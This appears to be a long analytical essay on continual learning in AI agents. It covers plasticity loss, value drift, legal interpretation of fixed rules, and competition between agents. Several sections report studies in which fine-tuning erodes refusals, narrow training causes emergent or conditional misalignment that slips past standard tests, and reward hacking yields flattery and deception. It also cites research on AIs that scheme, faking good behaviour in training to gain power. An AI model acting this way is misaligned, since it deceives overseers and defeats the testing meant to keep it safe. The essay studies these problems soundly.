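Developers can also prepare a model for later learning. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found that models pretrained with stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights at each step, gained more from fine-tuning. According to Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, stronger weight decay can make a model worse before fine-tuning. A developer that chooses settings by the score at the end of pretraining could therefore pick a model that learns less well afterwards.

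Full resets work reasonably well on image tasks but poorly on language models. *FIRE* (2026) tested them on language models that continued pretraining on new text. The reset models didn't outperform the originals, even though the originals had lost plasticity. A language model learns so much in its first round of training that fully resetting it does more harm than good. *FIRE*'s own method, which only partially reinitializes the weights, worked better.

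### Is forgetting "totally curable"?

In its summary of a 2026 interview with Sutton and Khurram Javed, Sequoia Capital attributes a much bigger claim to Sutton, that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. Sutton has a commercial interest in this claim because he founded Oak Lab, whose learning agents would need such a cure. The company hopes to build an agent that runs on just 20 watts, as Nichols reported in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026).

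The published algorithm doesn't support the claim. Dohare and colleagues, including Sutton, wrote in 2024 that continual backpropagation in its current form "does not tackle the forgetting problem". Their tests also weren't designed to measure forgetting. The ImageNet series rarely repeated a task, and the network that learned 100 kinds of object kept training on the old ones.

Continual backpropagation could cause forgetting. Suppose some of the tax assistant's units are active only for questions about inheritance, and nobody asks one for a while. Under the formula above, an inactive unit's score falls by 99 percent in about 460 steps. The algorithm may then replace the unit, and the assistant would lose some of what it had learned about inheritance.

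Dohare and colleagues suggest a score with a longer memory, which would keep such units from being replaced too soon. But the score only determines which units to restart. Ordinary training still changes the weights of all the others, so a solution would also have to protect the useful weights, as elastic weight consolidation is meant to do.

Such a combination is plausible, and "the ideas behind" the algorithm could include it. Sutton may also have newer results that Oak Lab hasn't published. For now, Zhang and colleagues' test on 100 sets of questions is the better guide. Even the best combination of remedies left the model unable to answer most of the questions.

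### Experience or a fresh start

An agent that keeps updating its weights can therefore still fall behind a changing world, as a frozen model does, because it can lose its ability to adapt well. Its early advantage over a frozen model may not last for decades.

Its operator could restart it from a saved copy. Suppose the tax assistant has trained every night for ten years and now struggles with new laws. A copy from its second year should learn them more easily, but it lacks eight years of experience with clients. If the operator has kept the records, the copy can train on them again, at a cost in computing and with some further loss of plasticity. If privacy rules required the operator to delete them, most of that experience is gone. (An operator might also restart an agent to undo changes in its goals, which is a separate matter.)

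Maintenance methods such as continual backpropagation might make restarts unnecessary. The longest tests so far ran for 5,000 image tasks and 100 million steps of simulated walking, in networks far smaller than a modern language model. These networks kept learning much longer than standard training allows, but no test has shown that a large network could do so for decades.

An agent that keeps its weights frozen and learns through notes avoids this problem. Its notes may become cluttered or outgrow its context, but the model's ability to learn from notes doesn't decline over time.

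## Does learning after deployment change what an agent aims at?

An agent's goals might change as it updates its knowledge. The human accountant in the earlier example stayed up to date without changing goals, but whether an AI agent could do the same depends partly on how closely its goals are tied to everything else it learns.

### Two pictures of an agent

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two ways an AI agent could have goals in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training to gain power later. An agent with "clean" goal-directedness has a goal that is separate from the knowledge and planning ability it uses to pursue it, so the same abilities could serve a different goal. An agent with "messy" goal-directedness acts from a mix of habits, impulses, tastes and rules of thumb, with no clear line between what it wants, believes and can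 do.

Carlsmith treats the difference as a matter of degree and puts people somewhere in the middle. They can work out how to do an unfamiliar task for almost any purpose, but they may also take a cookie as they walk past the jar without deciding to. He expects even quite advanced AI systems to stay somewhat messy, because rules of thumb are fast. A bond trader who has absorbed the right rules will often do better than one who reasons through every deal.

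In one thought experiment, an altruist agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away afterwards. Meanwhile, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to reinforce whatever led to good stacking. If goals are stored separately from skills, an altruist who tries hard to stack well will probably keep their original goals, since only their skills need improving. Carlsmith thinks it more plausible that the altruist would come to love good brickwork and feel revulsion at bad brickwork.

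Suppose the tax assistant learns from clients' ratings, and clients rate large refunds highly. On the clean picture, it gets better at finding legitimate deductions. On the messy picture, it may also come to favor large refunds and check receipts less carefully. Its knowledge of tax law could be equally good in both cases.

Even a goal stored in a separate slot might not stay fixed. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with pointing out that many different goals can lead to the same behavior in training. An agent that behaves well only so that it can make paperclips later could come to want staples instead without its score changing. Training keeps a goal fixed only to the extent that the goal affects the score. If the tax assistant's updates never include an operator who asks for help with fraud, those updates do nothing to maintain its unwillingness to help with fraud.

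### Harmless lessons that weakened refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that these refusals can weaken when a model later learns something unrelated. They trained two chat models further on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, and tested them on 330 prohibited requests before and after. The share of requests that received responses rated most harmful rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

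More recent models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave two models extra refusal training until they complied with none of the harmful requests in a test. The researchers then trained the models on harmless examples from Alpaca, updating either all the weights or only a small LoRA module.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance before | 0% | 0% |
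| After 100 examples, all weights | 85.7% | 72.4% |
| After 100 examples, LoRA | 24.5% | 0.1% |
| After 5,000 examples, LoRA | 58.8% | 21.2% |
| General knowledge score before | 66.5% | 74.0% |
| After 100 examples, all weights | 52.5% | 70.9% |

Llama also lost a good deal of general knowledge, so its weaker refusals may partly reflect broader damage. Qwen provides clearer evidence because it lost most of its refusals but only three points of general knowledge.

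The models could apparently still recognize harm. Inside the fine-tuned Llama model, the signal for refusing grew from layer to layer as before, but the signal for complying grew stronger. Guo and colleagues restored 97 percent of the original model's preference for refusing by copying in its final-layer activity. Ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful compliance back to zero.

This result counts against the hope that learning will change an agent's beliefs and leave its values alone, because the model kept the relevant knowledge but lost its trained refusal. However, a refusal is a response rather than a goal, so losing it doesn't necessarily mean that the model has begun to aim at harm, and none of these tests measures goals directly.

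Developers can limit the damage. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that training on school mathematics weakened refusals, though less than training on harmful material did. Its method, which protects the internal structure that refusals depend on, preserved refusals much better while keeping mathematics scores competitive.

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) also cites an earlier finding that models lose more of their safety when task training comes after safety training than when it comes before. An agent that learns on the job always gets its task training after its safety training, unless its operator keeps repeating the safety training.

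Reinforcement learning tends to preserve a model's older abilities, but it doesn't reliably preserve its values. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) cites cases in which flawed rewards led to flattery, deception and broader misbehavior. Cursor's live training of Composer also rewarded tricks that Cursor then had to remove.

### From one bad habit to many

Training on a narrow task can also change a model's behavior on unrelated topics. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. They did not find this effect, which they called emergent misalignment, in models trained on similar code that users had requested for teaching. This suggests that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the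 code itself.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested how general the effect is. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause it, then tested for eight kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and discrimination, with questions outside the subject of the training. Their score is the increase in misbehavior divided by the largest increase possible. A model that went from misbehaving in 20 percent of answers to 60 percent would score 0.5, because it rose 40 points out of a possible 80.

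| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

Training on the same questions with good answers had almost no effect, so the bad answers caused the change. Model size made no clear difference. The two newest models changed least, but this may not mean their values are more stable. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the training method reached less of it. Ministral also lost nearly seven points of general ability, which may have inflated its score. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

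Several groups have looked for ways to prevent or undo the effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule and found no strong case in which a model behaved better elsewhere while learning the narrow task equally well. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to reverse the effect, and it did not come back when the bad advice returned. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, most of this rapid recovery disappeared and bad advice could misalign the model again.

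Some apparent fixes only hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code, the model misbehaved on less than 0.4 percent of standard test questions. When the instructions asked it to put its answer in Python code, it misbehaved 25 percent of the time. Another version was trained on recipes that were harmful only if they contained fish. It misbehaved in 8.7 percent of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but in none of its answers to a user who was bored on a road trip.

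The tax assistant could go wrong in the same way. If it learned to overlook missing receipts from restaurants, it might behave correctly with salaried clients but still behave badly with any business that deals in cash. An examiner who tested it only on salaried clients would miss the problem.

### Is there a goal slot?

These results look like evidence for the messy picture, since training on code changed behavior toward everyone. But the mechanism may be compact. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looked for the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) most involved in the misbehavior. Three of the five highest-ranked locations were the same in every fine-tuned model it examined.

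In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) searched five small open models for a part of the weights that affected only safety. They identified the directions in which safety training had moved the weights most. Updates along those directions had unusually large effects, but they improved mathematical ability as readily as they increased harmfulness. When the researchers trained models on mathematics mixed with harmful examples, then removed those directions from the update, harmfulness and mathematical ability declined together.

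Guo and colleagues, by contrast, found that refusals depended heavily on a few directions, mostly in the last layers. Both findings can be right, because the few directions that are essential to refusing may also affect many other behaviors. Ponkshe and colleagues tested only linear directions, so a more complicated kind of separation remains possible. Even if a model stores its general character in something like a separate place, ordinary training can evidently change that character.

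### The system tested is the system used

Frozen weights avoid this problem, since users get the model that evaluators tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that learning during deployment would make such tests out of date, because nothing keeps the weights that hold safety training separate from those that hold skills.

One of its examples involves no malice. Users sometimes argue with a refusal, and most of those users have a legitimate purpose, so a model that learns from users' satisfaction will learn to give in. The tax assistant might refuse a deduction without a receipt, find that most clients who complain do have the receipt, and stop asking for it after thousands of updates.

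The Initiative's suggestions include logging what a model has learned, using a separate stable component for safety, and retesting the model whenever it moves too far from its tested state. Retesting would need a careful measure of that distance, since 100 harmless examples were enough to undo refusals in Guo and colleagues' experiment. Developers might also check after every update whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact, but nobody yet has mature tools for tracking those mechanisms as a model learns.

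The law also relies on models staying fixed. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, a Lawfare analysis, Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 single out some models by the computing power used to train them. Training compute becomes a poorer guide to what a model can do if the model gains abilities in use. If each user's copy learns separately, regulators also have at least as many models to oversee as there are users.

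Liability also becomes harder to assign. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that takes effective precautions against racial discrimination, a software company that adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent whose daily use gradually teaches the model to discriminate. The insurance agent caused the change but is the least able of the three to foresee or detect it. Regulators could monitor every copy continuously, but users would lose some privacy.

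### Testing where a system might go

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues propose testing how a system's behavior develops instead of testing it once at release. They write the probability of an output as p(· | z, x), where x is the input and z is the system's internal state, including its weights, memories and current context. This state never changes in a fully frozen system, but it does in a learning system, so the same question can get a different answer next month.

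Evaluators would run many copies of the system through long simulated deployments, some with ordinary users and some with hostile ones. At intervals they would pause the learning and test each copy's abilities and tendencies. They would then use the records to train a monitor that forecasts how a deployed copy will change, so that its operator could intervene early.

For the tax assistant, this might mean simulating 500 ten-year careers with different clients. Suppose the assistant becomes dishonest in one career in a thousand. The chance that this happens in none of the 500 simulations is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 percent. If a million copies were in use, each learning separately, about a thousand would become dishonest.

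Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that one bad career proves the danger exists, but no number of good ones rules it out. Forecasts could also fail if small differences in experience grow into large differences in behavior, as small errors do in weather forecasting. The researchers recommend that developers choose learning methods whose effects are easier to predict, limit how much a system can learn before its next test, and build in ways to pause or reverse the learning. Nobody has yet run such tests on a broad range of systems, so it is unclear whether these measures would be enough.

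### How much does freezing the weights protect?

A developer can test each update before releasing it, as Cursor does with Composer, so that every user gets a version that passed. This answers much of the Initiative's objection when all users share the same weights, but it works less well when each customer has a private version. If a thousand firms each had an assistant that learned every night, someone would have to test about 30,000 versions a month. Dubiński and colleagues also showed how easily a standard test can miss a problem.

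An agent's behavior can also change while its weights stay frozen. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that safeguards in current models can already weaken as a conversation goes on. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that agents can also become less safe as they store memories of past experience, even when those memories are only text in their context. In one test, an agent's safety was stable until it collapsed at round 60, so a short test at release would have missed this too. The study suggests that a specific incident can trigger such a collapse.

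The operator of a frozen model can still recover more easily. If the tax assistant has saved a note that restaurants never keep receipts, its operator can find the note and delete it, or start again with an empty memory and the weights that passed the original tests. An operator who undoes a bad weight update loses everything the agent has learned since.

At present, an agent can learn facts with little risk to its goals if it keeps them in files that someone checks. There is no similar assurance when it learns by updating its weights. Most of the evidence comes from short, deliberately chosen training runs, and no published test has followed a large model's values through years of ordinary updates, so the usual rate of value drift is unknown.

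Guo and colleagues' ten safety examples suggest that an operator could repair some of the damage after each round of learning. But the repair worked because the researchers knew which response had disappeared and had examples of it ready. An operator can't do the same for a scruple that nobody wrote down or thought to test.

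## How can fixed values apply to things that did not exist when they were set?

Even if learning never changed an agent's goals, the agent would keep encountering things that nobody had in mind when setting those goals. What the goals require in these new cases may be obvious or unsettled, and some discoveries make it hard even to say what the goals mean.

Suppose the tax assistant's one fixed goal is to help clients pay all the tax they owe and no more. A client earns wages through an app that launched last week. Wages are income whoever pays them, so the assistant only has to look up how the app reports them. This is the same problem as the outdated legal answers described earlier, and retrieval mostly solves it.

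Another client wins tokens in an online game. She can spend them on extra lives but can't sell them. The assistant could learn everything about the game and still not know whether the tokens are income, because the people who defined income may never have decided whether it includes things like this.

A discovery can also show that a concept was a mistake. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning released a substance called phlogiston, and that air full of it could not support a flame or keep an animal alive. A mine owner at the time might have resolved to keep the air underground free of phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier then showed that burning uses up oxygen, and chemists concluded that phlogiston did not exist. The owner's resolution would have turned out to refer to nothing, but the miners would still have needed breathable air.

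### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example of an unsettled boundary in a 1958 article, *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. A rule that bans vehicles from a public park clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this feature of rules open texture. However carefully a rule is worded, there will be cases where it is unclear whether its general terms apply.

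Better drafting can't remove the problem, because rule-makers can't foresee every situation and so haven't decided what they want in all of them. Hart imagines that the park's rule-makers wanted peace and quiet, and that someone then brings in an electric toy car. They never weighed quiet against the pleasure children get from toy cars, so their aim doesn't settle whether to allow it either. Somebody has to choose between the two, which makes the aim more definite.

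A fixed goal therefore doesn't determine every decision. Two copies of the tax assistant with the same goal could disagree about the game tokens even if neither had drifted. Once an assistant settled on an answer and applied it consistently, its goal would be slightly more specific than the one its developers gave it. It can't avoid this by refusing to decide, because the client's tax return will either include the tokens or leave them out.

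Lon Fuller, a critic of Hart's, replied the same year with a case where the rule's wording is clear but following it may be wrong. In his example, local patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but whether the rule should exclude it depends on the rule's purpose.

### One amendment, four technologies

American courts have been applying old legal wording to new machines for a century. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1791, protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. Police often need a judge's warrant for a search, so whether they need one to gather evidence in a new way can depend on whether the new method counts as a search.

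In the 1920s, federal agents spent months tapping the telephone lines of Roy Olmstead, who ran a large bootlegging business in Seattle, without ever entering his property. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the wiretapping was not a search under the Fourth Amendment. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that the agents had only listened, and that the telephone wires were no more part of Olmstead's house than the roads they ran along. Justice Louis Brandeis argued in dissent that the Amendment was meant to protect people's private lives from the government, which had since found new ways to intrude.

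Brandeis's view largely prevailed in *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public phone booth that Charles Katz used for illegal betting. Seven justices held that this was a search, because Katz was entitled to assume that his call was private. Justice Hugo Black, the only dissenter, argued that a conversation is not a person, house, paper or effect. He added that the Amendment's framers knew about eavesdropping and could have banned it.

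In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), agents had pointed a thermal camera at a house and found hot spots that suggested lamps for growing marijuana. The Court ruled 5–4 that this was a search. Justice Antonin Scalia wanted to preserve the degree of privacy people had in 1791, when nobody could have learned such things about a home without going inside. But his rule covers only technology that the general public doesn't use. Justice John Paul Stevens objected that the protection would therefore shrink as intrusive devices spread. People can now buy thermal cameras that plug into a phone, so the same scan might not count as a search today.

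In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained 127 days of location records for Timothy Carpenter's phone from phone companies without a warrant. The records contained 12,898 locations. Under rulings from the 1970s, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they share with a business. Five justices refused to extend those rulings to such a detailed record of a person's movements. Several dissenters argued that the records belonged to the companies, so the police had not searched anything of Carpenter's.

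| Case | Technology | What the majority held fixed | A search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmstead, 1928 | Telephone wiretap | The wording, read as covering physical things and places | No |
| Katz, 1967 | Listening device on a phone booth | The purpose of protecting privacy | Yes |
| Kyllo, 2001 | Thermal camera | The degree of privacy people had at home in 1791 | Yes |
| Carpenter, 2018 | Phone location records | The purpose, and the degree of privacy people had before such records existed | Yes |

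The US Supreme Court ruled that listening to a phone call without a warrant was constitutional in 1928 and unconstitutional in 1967, although the text of the Fourth Amendment had not changed. Justices in the two cases disagreed about what to preserve. Taft relied on the wording. Black relied on the wording and on expected applications, meaning the practices its drafters would have thought they were banning. Brandeis cared most about the amendment's purpose.

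Anyone who wants to freeze an AI agent's goals faces the same choice between a rule's wording and its purpose. Suppose the tax assistant must never disclose a client's records, and a lender asks what it can infer about a client's income from his electricity use. The wording allows an answer because an inference isn't a record, but the rule's purpose of protecting the client's privacy rules it out.

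### Translating a goal into a new picture of the world

Under open texture, a concept's clear cases stay clear, but a discovery like Lavoisier's removes even those. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains. A goal defined in terms of that model may no longer have a clear meaning once the agent adopts a better model. His example is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. In quantum physics, atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects.

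An agent could avoid the crisis if its goal referred only to its own inputs, such as a reward signal, since those exist under any model of the world. De Blanc rejects this because the agent might then tamper with the signal instead of improving the world.

He proposes translating the goal. Let U(o) be the value of each state o in the old model. The translation needs a map φ, which gives the probability φ(o|s) that a state s in the new model corresponds to each state o in the old one. The value of s is then the average value of the states it corresponds to:

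U_new(s) = Σₒ φ(o|s) U(o)

To choose φ, de Blanc also uses a second map, ψ, from the old model back to the new one. Suppose the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts there what some action would do, and translates the prediction back. With good maps, the result is close to what the new model predicts directly. For every action a, this means

T_new(a) ≈ ψ T_old(a) φ

where T(a) is the table of probabilities for moving from one state to another. The same has to hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar observations. A program adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch as small as possible, measured by the KL divergence (the same measure of difference between predictions that researchers use to study forgetting).

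de Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The second column below shows the best map from ten runs of the program, and the third shows the translated goal. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing in the third of the four old places.

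| Place in the new corridor | Corresponding old place | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The right end is still the right end, as we would hope. For the other goal, the map gives the highest value to place 4, next to the right end, and half credit to the middle. That is defensible, but so is counting three places from the left, and the original goal doesn't determine which is correct.

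de Blanc presents the method as a first attempt. It works only for models with a limited number of states, takes too much computing for large ones, and found several different solutions from different random starting points.

The method also matches concepts by what they predict, which may not be why anyone cared about them. This works well in the mine, where "full of phlogiston" and "short of oxygen" predict the same dying flames, so the owner's goal would become a sensible one about oxygen. But an agent with the goal of punishing witches might learn that there are none. Its old model predicted that witches would be people whose neighbors accused them after a bad harvest. Such people still exist, so the translated goal could be to go on punishing them. Because every state in the new model has to correspond to something in the old one, the method has no way to drop a goal that no longer makes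 sense.

### Drift or good judgment?

When an agent learns something new and reaches a different verdict, its values may have drifted, or it may have applied the same values correctly to new facts. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, suggest three signs of drift:

- The agent wants something that clearly contradicts its stated values, as any sensible listener would agree.
- A less-informed copy of the agent hears an accurate summary of what the agent now wants, or of its reasoning, and is confident that it has broken a rule the copy never wanted broken.
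- The verdict depends on something that the agent itself thinks shouldn't matter, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

To test these signs, imagine an agent with the values of a good doctor in 1800, who wants to heal patients and never harm them. After studying modern medicine, it comes to approve of stopping a patient's heart to repair a valve while a machine circulates the blood. New information should change the agent's view of such surgery, so a good test would find no drift in its values.

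Whether the agent contradicts its stated values depends on their wording. It clearly contradicts "never stop a beating heart", which makes the test raise a false alarm, but it doesn't clearly contradict "never harm a patient". Specific rules make real drift easier to spot, but they also make more good decisions look like drift. With a general rule, an agent that had come to enjoy unnecessary surgery could still describe it as healing.

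Asking a less-informed copy has a different weakness, because an accurate summary can cause a false alarm. "It now cuts open patients' chests and stops their hearts" is accurate, and it would horrify the doctor of 1800. A longer summary that mentioned the heart-lung machine and the survival rate might not. But a single damning summary counts as a sign of drift, and Finnveden and colleagues suggest having AI systems search for one. If one in a hundred accurate summaries caused a false alarm, a search through 500 independent ones would have a more than 99 percent chance of finding at least one that did.

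They also suggest letting the less-informed copy question the other's reasoning at length, which should clear up many misunderstandings. The more the copy learns, however, the more it is exposed to whatever might have caused the drift. (An institution could keep restoring fresh copies of the original agent to consult.)

Varying the order of the arguments works best in this case. If ten copies of the doctor read the evidence in ten different orders and all came to approve of the operation, the test would correctly show no drift. The test is more likely to miss drift than to raise a false alarm. A bad argument that exploits a mistake in every copy's reasoning could persuade all ten in any order. The copies could also disagree without having drifted, because the original values didn't cover the case.

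False alarms about drift cause harm. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution afraid of drift could choose a safe but inferior option and keep its agents away from the troubling information. In the medical case, the doctor's values would stay intact, but patients would die of heart conditions that surgeons could have repaired.

### Values from 1930

Researchers have recently built models that come close to having old values in a new world. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. Talkie can extend what it learned to something new, within limits. Given a few examples of Python, a modern programming language, and a function that encodes a message, it wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct programs were one-liners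 or small changes to the examples.

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked Talkie 12 moral questions adapted from opinion surveys. One answer was that hitting a misbehaving child is justifiable because it prevents worse behavior. Another was that marriage between people of different races is "unsuccessful" because racial differences harm harmony in marriage. A third supported the death penalty for murder on the grounds that no punishment for the crime could be too severe.

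The first two answers rest on claims about the world that evidence could refute, so an agent with these values that kept learning could drop both verdicts without changing its values. New facts would do less to change its view of the death penalty, because that view rests on what murderers deserve. This all assumes that the stated reasons are the real ones, and they may not be. A prejudiced person who loses one argument often finds another, and the researchers had selected answers in which the reason supported the verdict.

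The 240 people in the experiment each talked with either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and tried to predict its moral verdicts. Before and after, they rated on a seven-point scale how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the Talkie group and from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group. People who encounter old values directly seem to think less of them than they expected to.

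Talkie is imperfect evidence about 1930. Its training data accidentally included some later text, so its answers can reflect later events, including Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the founding of the United Nations. Levine and colleagues also used modern Claude models in its post-training, which they say inevitably had some influence on its behavior. Yakura and colleagues caution that Talkie's answers don't establish what people believed at the time, and *Chronologic* (2026) makes the broader point that the written record is a biased sample of the past.

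Outdated values may also stay hidden until someone raises a relevant subject. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918. When the researchers gave them a period phrase about "the Jewish question", the smaller model produced a hostile stereotype, and the larger one made up population figures that contradicted each other within three lines. Given a neutral opening for a news item, the larger model wrote a birth notice. These are single samples, but they suggest that a test of only neutral questions could miss many outdated values.

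*ProgressGym* (2024), by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, treats changing values as something an AI system could track. It provides 18 models, two for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, and tests whether alignment methods can follow moral change, predict it, and handle how AI and human values influence each other. The models are modern Llama models trained further on historical text, so they probably contain more modern knowledge than Talkie does. A method that extended the trend could help an agent move beyond the values of 1930. But a trend shows only which way values moved, and some future changes may be for the worse.

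### How developers revise written values

AI companies don't expect their own statements of values to last. OpenAI first published its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, in 2024. A later revision was meant to cover every reason for a model to refuse a request, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. As its products changed, the company then added rules for autonomous agents and for users under 18.

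Rules can also become unnecessary. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) mentions a rule that told earlier models to show their work before answering hard calculation problems, which newer models learn to do in training. OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution together with the case law that interprets it, but says that the Spec usually describes behavior up to three months ahead of what current models do, a much shorter horizon than the Fourth Amendment's.

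The October 29, 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on purposes. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values that now organize the document: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

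The new text warns against following instructions only literally, because a model that does so is least useful in cases its users didn't foresee. It also warns against the opposite mistake, in which a model privately decides what people really want and so takes the decision away from them. For example, the model may point out that a user will probably regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat that prediction as the user's decision.

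People can disagree about whether a value has changed even when they can compare the old and new texts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions of the spec and found the strictest principles unchanged and the order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users much the same. However, the revision dropped or cut back passages about loving humanity and being curious. OpenAI described this as retiring style guidance, but Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity isn't a matter of style.

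The constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026 has a few absolute prohibitions but mostly explains its reasons and asks the model to use judgment. It also says that words such as "good" and "ethical" have their ordinary meanings, whatever those turn out to be, and that parts of the document will probably look wrong in retrospect. A model that took the constitution seriously could therefore conclude that some practice its developers accept is wrong, much as people who believed in equality eventually concluded that slavery was wrong.

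Neither company's revisions reach models that have already finished training, and OpenAI acknowledges that even its latest model's training can lag behind the text.

### What each approach gets wrong

The developers' documents combine three ways of making values last: detailed rules, stated purposes and deference to an authority that can give new instructions.

| Approach | Typical mistake when circumstances change | Example |
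|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules | They cover too little or too much | The Court's reading in *Olmstead* left phone calls unprotected, and the park rule could ban a war memorial |
| Stated purposes | Whoever interprets the purpose fills its gaps with their own preferences | A model decides what a user "really" wants |
| Deference | The authority is slow, mistaken or no longer there | *Olmstead* stood for 39 years |

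Mistakes in detailed rules are at least easy to see. *Olmstead* made it clear that the Constitution didn't protect phone calls, and Congress restricted wiretapping in 1934, long before the Court changed its mind. Rules suit cases where a mistake would be disastrous and the boundary is fairly clear, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

Purposes adapt better, but mistakes in applying them are harder to notice because an agent can describe almost anything as serving a broad purpose. A purpose can also weaken as the world changes. *Katz* protects the privacy that people can reasonably expect, so if everyone gets used to constant surveillance, they may come to expect very little. An AI agent told to respect its users' expectations would have the same problem, especially if AI agents were doing the surveillance.

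Deference lets an agent keep one simple goal while its behavior changes with its instructions. This works well while the authority it defers to is competent, reachable and able to keep up with its questions. But if the authority's values get worse, the agent's behavior gets worse too, even though its goal has not changed.

The word "authority" also has open texture. Suppose the tax assistant's fixed goal is to follow its operator's instructions. The operator goes bankrupt, and one firm buys the software while another buys the client list. If the two firms give conflicting instructions, the assistant can't defer to its operator to decide which to follow, because it is unclear which firm is now the operator.

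## Would competition eliminate agents whose goals never change?

An agent can understand its goals perfectly, never drift from them, and still lose to rivals with different goals. An agent whose goals never change can keep learning and copy whatever its rivals do well, so its only disadvantage is what it gives up by pursuing those goals.

Suppose two tax assistants run on the same model and have the same information about tax law. One has the fixed goal of helping clients pay all the tax they owe and no more, while the other aims only to get as many clients as possible. They handle most returns identically, because most clients want an accurate return. But when a client asks for help hiding income, the honest assistant refuses and loses the client. How much business it loses depends on how many people want to cheat and how often the tax authority catches them. If the authority catches most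 of them, the honest assistant may even do better than the other.

A goal can also divert resources from growth without ruling out any action. An agent may use those resources to pursue the goal or to check that its successors will share it.

### A 1 percent handicap

Suppose a group of agents grows more slowly than its rivals because of its goals, and let s be the difference in yearly growth rates. After t years, the group's size relative to its rivals has changed by a factor of

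e^(−st)

If s is 0.01, or one percentage point a year, the factor is 0.37 after 100 years and 0.000045 after 1,000.

A group that starts with 99.9 percent of all resources has 999 times as much as its rivals combined. After a century it still has about 370 times as much, or 99.7 percent of the total. After a millennium it has only 0.045 times as much, or about 4 percent.

| Yearly handicap | Share after 100 years | Share after 1,000 years | Years until the share falls to half |
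|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 99.9% | 99.7% | 6,900 |
| 1 point | 99.7% | 4% | 690 |
| 10 points | 4% | Almost nothing | 69 |

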